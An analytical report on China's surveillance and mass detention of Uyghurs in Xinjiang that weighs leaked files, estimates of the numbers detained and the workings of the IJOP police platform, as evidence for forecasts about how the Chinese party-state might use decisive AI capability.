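# Xinjiang and China's domestic surveillance record as evidence about AI-empowered rule

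## The question to be answered, and the background it needs

Xinjiang is a region in the far north-west of China and the homeland of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language. Since 2016 the Chinese party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government, police and courts it directs) has used mass surveillance, data-driven policing and mass detention against the Uyghurs and neighbouring Muslim peoples. Officials used the technology of the late 2010s: face-recognition cameras, checkpoints, phone scanners, and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system that pools data on residents and sends officials the names of people to investigate.

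Writers on advanced AI often cite this record as evidence about what the Chinese government would do with decisive AI capability, given what it did with the technology it had. A government has decisive AI capability when its AI is so far ahead of what others have that nobody, at home or abroad, can effectively resist it any longer.

The American AI company Anthropic draws the inference in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. *2028* describes Xinjiang as a place where facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance enabled "repression at a scale that humans alone could not achieve", and predicts that the most capable AI models will make such surveillance cheaper and more pervasive. Four months earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors who might use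 AI to seize or hold power. He cited the repression of Uyghurs and thought that AI-enabled totalitarianism might be "the default outcome within China". Both texts argue that repression has always needed human enforcers and that AI may remove that need. It is less clear how far Xinjiang supports this argument, since the campaign there used a great many human enforcers as well as surveillance technology.

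### Who needs an answer

Officials who decide on export controls for AI chips need an answer soonest. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences before Chinese companies can use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Anthropic wants still tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It thinks the two measures could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The value of that lead depends on what Beijing would do if the United States didn't have it. Anthropic competes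 with the laboratories that the controls hold back, which is a good reason to check its reading of Xinjiang against other people's evidence.

The argument over racing or slowing down depends on the same judgement. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Its plan starts with outside evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among democracies and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The essay also asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported this request and the hostile Chinese reply. The LessWrong forum post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) pointed out that anyone weighing a slowdown should ask how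 large the gap between American and Chinese models would become if American companies slowed, and not only how large it is today.

That calculation gives the chance of a Chinese lead. The case for fearing one is less well supported. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but called the claim of grave danger from a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated".

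Governments elsewhere, researchers choosing an employer, and voters also have to decide which country's lead in AI they would rather live with. They need to compare China with the United States, and China's record isn't evidence of how Washington would behave. Amodei's own ranking put democracies with strong AI second. He argued that AI tools need so few people to operate them that an elected government might get around the safeguards that keep its army and intelligence services from turning on its own citizens.

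### Why the question is conditional

China does not have decisive AI capability, and its best models trail the leading American ones by some months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in May 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June, roughly equalled an OpenAI model from December 2025.

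The ranking changes quickly. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. The article quotes the China scholar Samm Sacks, who calls the gap between the two countries' models "narrow and fragile". The November chip rule may widen the gap again.

A lead of several months in AI does not amount to decisive capability, since American companies have held one since 2023 and it has not let the United States dictate to China. China's lag matters much less inside the country than outside it. The police in Xinjiang do not need a better model than OpenAI's to outmatch a Uyghur farmer with a monitored phone, so a government with the second-best AI in the world could still become very hard for its own subjects to resist.

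### Three forecasts

The people whom such a government might rule stand in very different relations to it, so the question needs three forecasts:

- rule over groups that the party-state thinks disloyal, such as Uyghurs and Tibetans;
- rule over the Han, the ethnic Chinese majority, who make up about nine-tenths of the country's population;
- rule over people outside China.

Xinjiang is direct evidence of how AI-empowered rule affects groups under suspicion. Its value as evidence about the Han majority depends on how far the same methods have spread to the rest of China and whether officials use them there for the same ends.

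China's domestic record is weakest as evidence about people outside China. In Xinjiang the party-state already had the territory, police stations, identity cards and courts, and it regarded the population as its own to govern. None of that is true of Japan or Brazil. The armed force and wealth of other states are the main restraints on Beijing abroad, and its record of policing at home does not test either. Amodei also treats repression at home and power over other countries as separate concerns, and he arrives at a "global totalitarian dictatorship" only by combining them.

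Anthropic tries to bridge this gap by pointing to China's exports of surveillance technology, which it says have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. But the buyers are governments that use the technology to police their own citizens, and selling it to them falls short of ruling those citizens. In *Turning ghosts into humans* (2021), Michael Clarke, a visiting fellow at the University of Technology Sydney, cites research by Sheena Greitens on the spread of these systems to more than 100 countries with every type of regime. He also reports that demand from the recipients drives the trade as well as supply from China.

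### Xinjiang and its peoples

Xinjiang covers about a sixth of China's territory and borders eight countries, including Kazakhstan, Afghanistan and Pakistan. The Qing empire conquered it in the 1750s and made it a province in 1884; the name means "new frontier". Local leaders declared an East Turkestan republic in 1933 and again in 1944, but neither lasted. Communist forces took control in 1949. In 1955 Beijing gave the region its current name, the Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region, though the regional government has little room to depart from central policy.

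The 2020 census counted just under 26 million residents in Xinjiang, about 45 per cent of them Uyghur and 42 per cent Han. In the early 1950s the Han share was well under a tenth. The term "Turkic Muslims" covers Uyghurs, Kazakhs, Kyrgyz and some smaller Muslim peoples, who together numbered about 13 million when the crackdown began. It excludes the Hui, who are Muslims but speak Chinese.

### How the Party directs police and courts

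Every Chinese province, city and county has both a Party secretary and a head of government, and the secretary is senior. In Xinjiang the head of government, called the chairman, is by custom a Uyghur, while the Party secretaries of recent decades have all been Han. Police, prosecutors and courts answer to the Party's political-legal committees, which set their priorities at every level from the centre down to the county. Judges have no mandate to act as a check, and no court has the power to stop the Party when it decides to detain a whole class of people. In January 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, told Chinese courts to resist the Western idea of judicial independence.

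The party-state calls much of these bodies' work "stability maintenance," its term for preventing protest and disorder. Police across China keep special watch on "key persons," a set of categories that includes dissidents, some minorities, and petitioners, who take grievances to higher authorities. This is preventive repression, which means acting against people for what they might do rather than punishing them for what they did.

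Predictive policing can serve the same end. Police use data to pick out people or places for attention before there is evidence of any offence. In Xinjiang the result was often a flag, which is an IJOP notice naming a person as suspicious. An official then had to check it.

The re-education camps, which officials call vocational education and training centres, were also preventive. They were closed facilities where the authorities held people without trial. Clarke quotes Xu Guixiang, a spokesman for the regional government, who said in May 2021 that the system was necessary to "remove extremist thoughts".

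### Chronology, 2009 to 2019

- July 2009: A protest in Urumqi, the regional capital, over the killing of Uyghur workers at a factory in southern China turned into riots. By the official count 197 people died, most of them Han. The government then cut the region off from the internet for about ten months.
- October 2013: A car drove into a crowd at Tiananmen Square in Beijing. Two bystanders and the three people in the car died, and the authorities blamed Uyghur separatists.
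- March to May 2014: Attackers with knives killed 31 people at the railway station in Kunming, in south-western China. In Urumqi, attackers struck a railway station at the end of a visit by China's leader, Xi Jinping, and three weeks later others bombed a street market, killing 39.
- May 2014: The authorities launched the Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism. Shen, in *AI Dreams and Authoritarian Nightmares*, describes it as turning Xinjiang into a testing ground for new technologies of social control.
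- December 2015: China's legislature passed the country's first national anti-terrorism law. Its definition of terrorism takes in "advocacy" as well as violence.
- August 2016: Chen Quanguo became Party secretary of Xinjiang after five years in the same post in Tibet.
- March 2017: The regional government issued "de-extremification" rules with fifteen signs of extremist thinking, among them face coverings and "irregular" beards.
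- April 2017: The authorities began to fill the camps, on the dating in Radio Free Asia's *China Claims All Xinjiang Detainees Have ‘Graduated’*. The United Nations and human rights groups later estimated that between one and two million people had passed into detention, as Cadell (2019), in *China says people held in Xinjiang camps have 'graduated', condemns U.S. bill*, reported for Reuters.
- October 2018: Regional lawmakers amended the rules of March 2017 to authorise the training centres, some eighteen months after the camps had begun to fill.
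- December 2019: Shohrat Zakir, the regional chairman, announced that all the trainees had "graduated".

Scholars disagree about what led to the camps. Terrorist attacks preceded them, but the first mass detentions began nearly three years after the market bombing.

In December 2019 Zakir announced that all the trainees had "graduated", an official description that does not by itself establish that anyone went free. The announcement came about a week after a vote in the US Congress for a bill on Uyghur human rights. *Trainees 'have all graduated' from centers* (Cui, 2019), the state newspaper's account, added that the centres would now be open to any local who wished to attend. Radio Free Asia noted that Zakir did not make clear whether the people inside had gone home. Uyghurs and others from the region told the Associated Press that the authorities were still holding their relatives in camps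 and prisons (Wang, 2019, *China claims everyone in Xinjiang camps has 'graduated'*).

### The order of the steps

Disputes like these are the reason to begin with the sources. Leaked police files, satellite images, tenders, testimony and official statements differ a good deal in what they can prove. For any practice, it helps to ask whether the evidence shows that officials planned it, bought the equipment, installed it, used it, or had an effect with it. Shen quotes a 2017 national AI plan which promised that AI would play an "irreplaceable role in effectively maintaining social stability". That is good evidence of a plan, but not of purchase, installation, use or effect.

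Once the sources are in order, we can reconstruct how officials chose people for detention and what happened after the camps. The next step is to exclude the social credit system, a loose set of blacklists, compliance records and local schemes that mostly concern businesses and legal obligations. Foreign accounts often combine it with Xinjiang and describe a single system that scores every citizen. No such system exists, so a forecast should not be based on it.

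The report then covers how the methods actually used in Xinjiang spread beyond the region and why the party-state acted as it did there, because the forecast for the Han majority depends on both. If its reasons were peculiar to Xinjiang, better tools alone would not lead it to treat Shanghai the same way. AI comes late in the order because we can't judge what better technology would add without knowing how much earlier technology contributed to the repression in Xinjiang. That part starts with the limits on repression that AI might remove, then turns to how Chinese authorities already use it.

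## Grading the sources and counting the detained

Nobody outside the Chinese government has counted the people in Xinjiang's camps, and possibly nobody inside it has either, since a secret order of November 2017 barred camp staff from aggregating their data. Every figure in circulation is an estimate, and its reliability depends on its sources.

### Stages of evidence

The five stages are planned, bought, installed, used and effective. A practice counts as used only when officials have applied it to actual people, and as effective only when it has produced the result they wanted or another measurable result. Proof of one stage is weak evidence for the next. The secret order of 2017 required the camps to hold people for at least a year and to let them telephone their relatives every week. The former detainees who spoke to the UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), described stays of between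 two and 18 months, and about half had no contact with their families in that time. The order is therefore proof of what the regional leadership planned, but weak evidence of what the guards did.

Claims about effects are the hardest to prove. The government reports no terrorist attack in Xinjiang since 2016 and credits its own measures, but the camps, the checkpoints, the extra police and other things all changed in the same months, so it's impossible to tell from the timing which of them, if any, stopped the attacks.

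### The leaked files

The China Cables, which came out in November 2019, contain the nine-page order of 2017, four police bulletins on the IJOP and a court judgment. A chain of exiled Uyghurs had passed them to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). James Mulvenon, a specialist in classified Chinese documents at an American intelligence contractor, found that they matched every official template he had seen. Linguists and Xinjiang scholars also thought them genuine, and former detainees corroborated the contents. The Chinese embassy in London called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news" and denied that any such orders existed, but did not identify a particular error in them.

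The Xinjiang Papers come from higher up. The New York Times summarised them in the same month, and full transcripts of 11 speeches and orders followed two years later. The papers contain the regional leadership's order to "round up all who should be rounded up", and speeches by Xi Jinping that link him to much of the crackdown. According to ChinaFile, an online magazine on China, Xi does not speak directly in them about mass internment in camps.

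The largest of the three leaks, the Xinjiang Police Files, dates from 2022. A hacker took the files from police networks in Konasheher and Tekes counties and gave them to Adrian Zenz, a German researcher at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington. In *The Xinjiang Police Files*, Zenz (2022) describes tens of thousands of items, including camp security instructions, spreadsheets on about 286,000 residents of Konasheher, and more than 5,000 photographs of people the police had brought in. He could confirm that 2,884 of those people were detainees. The files also contain rare evidence on whether the camps worked. In a May 2017 speech, Chen Quanguo, the Party secretary who ran the campaign, admitted that some detainees might not be properly transformed even after three or five years.

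To authenticate the files, Zenz compared identity numbers with outside sources, examined the dates and camera serial numbers stored in the photographs, and checked speeches against public reports of the same meetings. One official report confirms that Zhao Kezhi, the minister of public security, attended the Urumqi event where, according to the leaked transcript, he spoke. News organisations independently matched photographs of the camps to satellite images. Zenz concedes that a forger could build plausible files from public material, but he thinks only the Chinese government could have produced so many, including hundreds of portraits of police officers and scenes from inside police stations. When ChinaFile asked about Xi's part in expanding detention, the Chinese embassy in Washington referred it to a statement that defended the policy, praising "decisive, robust and effective deradicalization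 measures", but did not address the documents.

A remaining weakness is that Zenz helped publish six of the eight releases of internal documents from Xinjiang that he lists. Agreement between leaks is therefore less independent than it looks, and the checks against official reports, satellite images and witnesses deserve more weight. OHCHR sensibly based no finding on a leaked document alone. It took steps to verify some of the documents and judged them highly likely to be authentic. It could not verify others, though it saw no sign of forgery.

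### Purchases, buildings, court figures and witnesses

Tenders and budgets show what officials set out to buy. Jessica Batke, a China analyst, collected several examples in *Where did the one million figure for detentions in Xinjiang's camps come from?* (2019). In one, Agence France-Presse went through more than 1,500 public documents and found that an education bureau in Hotan county, which oversaw at least one camp, had ordered 194,000 Chinese-language practice books and 11,310 pairs of shoes in one month. Orders of that size suggest a great many detainees, but they can't be used to calculate how many.

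Satellite images show what the authorities built, and when. According to BuzzFeed News' *China Secretly Built A Vast New Infrastructure To Imprison Muslims*, the government began the largest new camps in the spring of 2018 and had finished several by October. Images are stronger evidence when combined with tenders. In Qaghiliq county, a tender from August 2017 covered eight buildings for a re-education school next to a detention centre. Zenz (2019), in *Wash Brains, Cleanse Hearts*, matched the tender to images of the site, which show the detention centre growing from four buildings to 12 during 2018. However, images do not show how many people the buildings hold. Experts consulted by the BBC estimated that one site, at Dabancheng near Urumqi, could hold anywhere from 11,000 people in single rooms to 130,000 in dormitories.

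The official figures for formal imprisonment are unusually good. The Xinjiang Victims Database, a civil-society project that records individual detainees, has compared them with other evidence about the crackdown, and its *A simple model to estimate sentence numbers from prosecution numbers in Xinjiang* (2024) calls them a rare case of a source that is both official and accurate. By these figures, which OHCHR also used, the region's courts sentenced 30,595 people in 2016 and 99,326 in 2017. The share who received terms of about five years or more rose from 27 per cent to 87 per cent.

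The court stopped publishing the breakdown in 2019, after the campaign group Human Rights Watch drew attention to it. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *UHRP Analysis Finds 1 in 26 Uyghurs Imprisoned* reports that the prosecutors' office left its own yearly total out of its report for 2023.

Former detainees are the best source for what happened inside the camps. OHCHR interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge of Xinjiang, 26 of whom had been inside detention facilities as detainees or staff. About two-thirds of the former detainees described treatment that would amount to torture or other ill-treatment. More than a third of the 40 had never told their stories in public, which makes it less likely that they were repeating one another. But nobody can derive a detention rate from this sample, because it includes only people whom UN staff could reach safely, and 16 of the 40 were Kazakhs,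 a far smaller group in Xinjiang than the Uyghurs.

### How researchers arrived at a million

The familiar figure for the number detained comes from two estimates made in 2018. For one, Chinese Human Rights Defenders, a campaign group in Washington, interviewed eight Uyghurs from eight villages in southern Xinjiang and asked each how many people the authorities had taken from the village. The answers ranged from 8 to 20 per cent and averaged 12.8 per cent. The group rounded this down to 10 per cent and applied it to the whole region, which gave 1.1 million.

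Zenz started from a table that Chinese security officials had supposedly leaked to Istiqlal, a Uyghur exile broadcaster in Turkey. It listed about 892,000 detainees in 68 counties in the spring of 2018. For 27 counties with overwhelmingly Turkic populations, the table listed 693,273 detainees among 4.45 million adults. Batke puts that rate at 12.3 per cent, but dividing the two numbers gives 15.6. Zenz assumed a detention rate of 10 per cent for areas with a Turkic majority and 5 per cent for the rest, and reached an upper estimate of 1.06 million. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *More than 1 million Muslims are detained in China* (2019) quotes his caveat that the result was "predicated upon the supposed validity of the stated sources".

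The figure of a million became famous in August 2018, when the UN's committee on racial discrimination said it had received "many credible reports" of that many Uyghurs in camps. Newspapers repeated the figure, but the committee's written conclusions gave a range from tens of thousands to over a million.

By late 2019 Zenz had better local data. Government spreadsheets from six Uyghur villages in Yarkand county covered 3,249 adults, and 511 of them, or 15.7 per cent, were in some form of custody. Village rates ranged from 8.5 to 28.4 per cent. Zenz now assumed that the authorities were holding 16 per cent of Turkic adults where Turkic peoples made up at least 40 per cent of the population, 12.5 per cent where they made up 30 to 40 per cent, and 10 per cent elsewhere. He also added the Hui, at 4.5 per cent. Multiplying these shares by the adult population gave him 1.6 million people in custody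 at one time. He allowed for another 177,000 people already released, which brought the total ever detained to 1.8 million. He called this a speculative upper limit and put the minimum at 900,000.

The total depends most on the share of people assumed to be detained. Zenz's upper estimate grew by some 740,000 between the two papers. Newer population figures explain about 100,000 of the increase, the allowance for releases explains another 177,000, and higher assumed shares explain nearly all the rest. Each percentage point adds roughly 100,000 people. The assumed share changed most where the evidence for it was weakest. Zenz had spreadsheets for Uyghur villages but no comparable data for cities or for districts with a large Han population. He at least doubled the rate in those places because witnesses reported more arrests and spending on detention centres had jumped.

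Food budgets can be used to check the number of detainees without relying on an assumed share. In 2018 the regional government gave its minority prefectures 1.59 billion yuan to feed people in the training centres. That would feed about 395,000 people for a year at 11 yuan a day, the allowance for an ordinary Chinese soldier, or nearly a million at 4.5 yuan. Former detainees describe meals much worse than a soldier's, so 395,000 is probably close to the minimum, unless officials stole much of the money or left it unspent.

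### One county: Konasheher

Konasheher is a mostly Uyghur county in Kashgar Prefecture, in the south-west of the region. Detention estimates for the county need less extrapolation than those for anywhere else, because the spreadsheets in the Police Files cover almost its entire population in 2018. Zenz estimates that between 12.3 and 12.7 per cent of the county's minority adults were in a camp, a detention centre or a prison. ICIJ puts the number at about 23,000 people. Together, these figures imply a minority adult population of about 184,000.

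The files list around 8,000 detainees in the county's two camps, or 4.3 per cent of those adults. That leaves about 15,000 people who must have been elsewhere. A separate leak to the Associated Press helps account for them. The Uyghur Human Rights Project reports that it showed courts had sentenced about one in 25 of the county's people, or roughly 11,000, to prison. If the two leaks describe the same period, Konasheher had at least as many people in prison as in its camps, with a few thousand more in detention centres.

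If the whole region had looked like Konasheher, about 8.4 million of its 13 million Turkic Muslims would have been adults. Of those adults, 12.5 per cent, or just over a million, would have been in custody of some kind, but only 4.3 per cent, or about 360,000, would have been in camps. A headline about "a million in camps" uses the figure for all custody as if it were the figure for camps.

Konasheher is only one county, and its data are available because a hacker happened to get into its police network. It is in the rural Uyghur south, which the campaign hit hardest, so its overall detention rate is probably higher than the rates in Urumqi or the Kazakh districts of the north. The share of its detainees held in camps may be unusually low. In a town in Aksu in August 2017, local records listed 126 people in custody, of whom 106 were in re-education and only six were in prison. The spreadsheets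 also cover only people in custody in 2018, so they miss anyone the authorities had already released or had yet to arrest.

On this evidence, the party-state was probably holding between several hundred thousand and a little over a million people without trial at the peak in 2018. Zenz's 1.8 million is a possible total for everyone ever detained, but it assumes high detention rates in places with hardly any local data. Zhao Kezhi's leaked speech of June 2018 doesn't settle the number. He complained repeatedly of overcrowding and said that two million people were influenced by separatist or pan-Turkic ideas and another two million in the south by religious extremism, but, as ChinaFile points out, he never said that the authorities had locked up either group. In Batke's terms, the estimates are still credible but not precise. They come from people in a position to know, but no outsider has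 been able to verify them.

### Camps, prisons and double counting

The police could send someone to a camp without a charge, a lawyer or a fixed term, whereas prison required a prosecution and a sentence, however hasty. Xinjiang Victims Database's *Life after prison?* (2026) treats the two as parallel systems of comparable size, and imprisonment as badly under-reported.

Clarke gives the figure most writers use for imprisonment, 533,000 prosecutions from 2017 to 2020, which is probably somewhat too high. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2022), a news release on the official statistics, reports 540,826 prosecutions for the five years to 2021, and the yearly figures for 2017 to 2020 add up to 496,223. Half a million is a safe round number. Since Chinese courts convict about 99.9 per cent of defendants, nearly all of these people will have been found guilty.

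The statistics behind the half million figure cover every kind of crime and every ethnic group, although Clarke describes the people counted as accused under broad definitions of extremism and terrorism. OHCHR tried to separate the terrorism and extremism cases but could not. Xinjiang's courts were sentencing about 30,000 people a year before the camps began to fill. At that pace, about 120,000 of the half million would have gone through the courts anyway, which puts the excess closer to 375,000.

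The estimates of a million detainees and half a million prosecutions cannot be added to give a total of 1.5 million people, because the same person could go through both systems. The police took many people to a police station or detention centre first and then to a camp, and courts later sent some of them to prison. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China (2020), a US government body that monitors human rights in China, thought that the rise in sentencing might reflect a move out of the camps. Some former detainees told OHCHR about hearings inside the camps where officials made them choose their offence from a list of more than 70. Several then received a prison term that the authorities apparently waived.

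The total would be 1.5 million if nobody moved from a camp to a prison, but still one million if every prosecuted person had been in a camp first. No published source gives the number of people who were held in both. The Yarkand spreadsheets and the Konasheher percentages already include prisoners, so adding the prosecutions to an estimate based on either counts the same people twice.

### The case against Zenz, and Beijing's denial

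Zenz and Chinese Human Rights Defenders produced the first estimates of the number detained, and critics have attacked both. In The Grayzone, an American website, Ajit Singh and Max Blumenthal called the group "U.S.-backed" and Zenz a "far-right researcher" who felt "led by God" against Beijing. The China Project's *Taking China's counterterrorism narrative — but also the scale of arbitrary detentions — seriously* answered that this was largely character assassination, and that the group, Zenz, satellite images and government documents all lead to the same conclusion. That claims too much, since satellite images don't yield a head count, and the two estimates agree partly because Zenz and the group each rounded to 10 per cent.

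Readers have better reasons to be cautious about Zenz's work. He works for an organisation set up to oppose communism, and his 2019 article sets Xi beside Hitler and Stalin and calls for international action. He also replaced that article's references to his local files with code numbers to protect a source, so readers could not check the village rates. In February 2022, nearly half of the Xinjiang Victims Database's entries on people interned under Chen Quanguo came from files that Zenz had obtained, so anyone who uses the database to confirm his findings may be checking them against his own data.

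The replies to these points are fairly strong. Zenz's article on the Police Files was peer reviewed, and he put many of the original documents and images online. The Chinese government has confirmed much of what the victims database contains. In April 2021 officials announced that they had looked into 12,050 people listed there. They said 1,342 were invented and confirmed that the other 10,708, nearly nine in ten, were real people. Of these, 3,244 had criminal convictions and 238 had died.

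Beijing's position on the camps has changed. In August 2018 Chinese representatives told the UN committee that "there is no such thing as re-education centers". Two months later the regional government wrote the centres into law. Officials have since called them "schools by nature", set up to prevent terrorism, and said trainees were free to join or leave. When asked how many there were, the government replied that the number "is dynamic, as people are continuously coming and going".

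The government's own publications undermine its claim that people attend the centres by choice. Its White Paper of August 2019 describes the centres as residential and states that people enter them after a decision by a court or the police. Chinese officials may have a point about the number of trainees, though. Zenz himself accepted that the training centres alone probably held fewer than a million people, and he reached his higher totals by including detention centres and other forms of custody. Treating the official denial as the record is still as much of a mistake as treating the estimate of 1.8 million that way, because the denial offers no alternative figure.

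### What the UN concluded, and the dispute over genocide

OHCHR published its assessment on 31 August 2022. It had been asking for access to Xinjiang since 2018, and in March 2021 it sent Beijing a list of specific questions but received no formal response. The then High Commissioner visited the region in May 2022. The office concluded that large-scale arbitrary detention took place in the camps, at least from 2017 to 2019, and affected a substantial proportion of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples. It found the allegations of torture credible but would not confirm any estimate of the total number detained. It wrote that what had happened "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity".

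The office wrote "may" out of caution, because it is not a court. According to Amnesty International's *Accountability needed for crimes against humanity in Xinjiang* (2022), the organisation had already concluded that the abuses amounted to crimes against humanity. China responded officially that the office's assessment "distorts China's laws and policies" and "wantonly smears and slanders China" (quoted in WorldECR, 2022).

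The US State Department accused China of genocide, but OHCHR did not. Canadian lawmakers passed a declaration in February 2021 that also called it genocide, Digital Journal reported. People who accept the same facts about the camps disagree over the word because of its legal definition. Crimes against humanity are acts such as imprisonment or torture committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Genocide, under the UN convention of 1948, requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Measures to prevent births within the group count as genocide if they serve that intent, even if no one is killed.

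Those who allege genocide point to births more than to the camps. Zenz calculates from official reports that the rate of natural population growth in Kashgar and Hotan, the two big Uyghur prefectures of the south, was about 85 per cent lower in 2018 than at its 2013 peak. OHCHR found serious indications that officials had enforced birth control in coercive and discriminatory ways. Zenz calls the policies as a whole a "slow form of genocide". Others answer that the same measures could instead be meant to assimilate the Uyghurs and break their capacity to resist, and that the Genocide Convention does not cover the destruction of a culture alone.

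Clarke writes that a central controversy about Xinjiang is whether Beijing wants to remove any possibility of future resistance or wants the Uyghurs to cease to exist as a separate people. Intent matters more for a forecast than the legal label does, because a government that wants to prevent resistance has some reason to ease off once it feels secure.

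## Reconstructing how people were selected for detention

Officials in Xinjiang found people to detain in two main ways. The IJOP sent them names, and teams of officials posted to the villages drew up their own lists. The two overlapped, because the teams entered what they learned on home visits into the platform and investigated the people it flagged. Either way, an official decided whether someone went to a camp. China's constitution requires a prosecutor or a court to approve every arrest, but Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) found no sign that either took part in these decisions.

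### Taking the police app apart

A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor, supplied the IJOP. Police and other officials use it through a phone app. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it to work out how it functions. Human Rights Watch published the results in May 2019 as *China's Algorithms of Repression*.

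The researchers had no username or password and never connected to the IJOP's servers. They could rebuild many of the app's screens and read the code behind others, but they saw no real data about anyone. Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App "IJOP"* (2018) marks each finding as proven, assumed or unclear. It considers it proven that the app records people's blood type and political views and receives electricity readings from headquarters. It lists a database on religious atmosphere and re-education as assumed, and the purpose of a feature for scanning book titles as unclear. The app is therefore good evidence of what the authorities had built and installed by November 2017, the date of the version examined, but not of how often the police used each function.

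Officials mainly use the app to collect personal data, report anything suspicious, and receive "investigative missions". When they enter a person's details, they can choose from a menu of 36 "person types" that the authorities single out for special attention. Another menu lists 51 suspect network tools. Most are foreign messaging services such as WhatsApp, Viber and Telegram, and others are virtual private networks (VPNs), which can get round internet blocks. Chinese law does not make it a crime for an individual to use any of these tools.

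Much of the system appeared to work through simple if-then rules. One rule was that if the person driving a car was not its registered owner, that person should be investigated. Human Rights Watch had access only to the app, so it could not tell whether the central system also ran more sophisticated analysis, and it described that system as largely a black box.

Nobody outside can rule out machine learning at the centre of the IJOP, but there is no public evidence that it selected people for detention. Mulvenon, the documents specialist who vouched for the China Cables, told ICIJ that the platform was a "cybernetic brain" that substituted artificial intelligence for human judgment. The app's code suggests otherwise, since nearly every alert ends with a form on which an official has to say whether the person seems suspicious. Some of the cameras that supplied the IJOP did use AI to recognise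 faces, but that is a much narrower task than judging whether someone is dangerous. The general approach did not depend on a Chinese breakthrough either. According to an Associated Press investigation that Fortune (2025) carried, American companies brought predictive policing to China and sold the police and surveillance firms there billions of dollars' worth of technology.

### From the electricity meter to the camp

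In a hypothetical case, a farmer's household in Kashgar suddenly starts using much more electricity than usual. The steps in this example come from the app and from official documents that Human Rights Watch collected.

An official who visited his home has already entered his height, the colour of his car and details of his religious and political status into the platform, all linked to his identity card number. Checkpoints log his movements. Some have machines called "data doors" that also collect his phone's identifying codes without his knowledge. Street cameras and devices that detect nearby phones and computers add to the record. When he buys petrol he has to swipe his identity card, so the system can check whether he is the car's registered owner.

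His electricity use then exceeds the level the system treats as normal, which Human Rights Watch could not determine. The IJOP sends a local official an alert with the dates and the meter reading, and the official goes to the house to ask for an explanation. The official's form lists possible reasons, including new household appliances, renovation and being a farmer. It also has an entry for tools with "no reasonable domestic use" and another for people who have no explanation. The official must also say whether the police should investigate in depth.

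If the official picks "farmer", the matter may end there. Otherwise, questions may follow about the man's phone, bank account and relatives abroad, and the police may then watch, intern or arrest him. For people the system flags at a checkpoint, the code contains three instructions: collect information, hold for interrogation, or arrest immediately.

Surveillance could itself amount to confinement. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim spent several weeks in a police detention centre for "disturbing social order". A week after his release, an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and the police told him to stay out of public places. When he objected that he had been able to go out freely the week before, an officer explained that the police updated the list every day.

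The IJOP also sent alerts about people whose phone, identity card or car had gone "off-grid", people who had stayed abroad too long, and people using a phone registered to someone else. It flagged the relatives of many of these people too, so an official could visit a man because his brother had a new phone number. Trying to avoid attention could make matters worse. After a frightening call from the police about her phone number, one woman bought a new SIM card with her son's identity card and used it to call her daughter abroad. Two days later the authorities detained both mother and son.

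The best-documented case of a flag leading to a camp is that of a woman Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T. According to her police entry, the IJOP flagged her for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. The entry includes the length of the calls to the second. Human Rights Watch called the number, and Ms. T's sister answered.

Most of the app's rules don't mention ethnicity or religion, and the platform appears to collect data on everyone in Xinjiang, including the Han. But the people it helped to put in camps were overwhelmingly Turkic Muslims, so the discrimination must have come largely from decisions about whom to search for and whom to detain. The leaked bulletins record some of those decisions.

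### The bulletins of June 2017

The four IJOP bulletins in the China Cables date from a two-week period in June 2017. The command centre for the regional crackdown sent them to local Party officials, with handwritten instructions from Zhu Hailun, the region's top security official. They describe the platform's searches in enough detail to reveal some of its rules.

One search flagged people solely by how many times they had opened and closed a phone account. *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) reports that 4,122 people had done so at least three times with the same identity card since September 2015. Local officials had to review them one by one and report any detentions within three days.

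A larger search covered users of Zapya, an app for sharing files between phones without an internet connection. In *Bulletin No. 20* (2017), the command centre counted 1,869,310 Uyghur users in Xinjiang over the previous year. It checked them against other lists, such as those of unauthorised imams, people with relatives or contacts on police lists, and people who had stayed abroad. That produced 40,557 names for investigation, or about 2 per cent of the users. The bulletin's breakdown includes 26,602 criminal detainees but only 32 people who had joined terrorist organisations. Anyone officials could not yet clear was to go into "concentrated training" for further screening.

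*Bulletin No. 2* (2017) applies the same principle to people from Xinjiang with foreign papers. If such a person had entered China and still held Chinese citizenship, officials who could not rule out terrorism were to intern them first and examine the case afterwards. Officials therefore did not need the grounds for suspicion that police in an ordinary investigation need before they detain someone for long.

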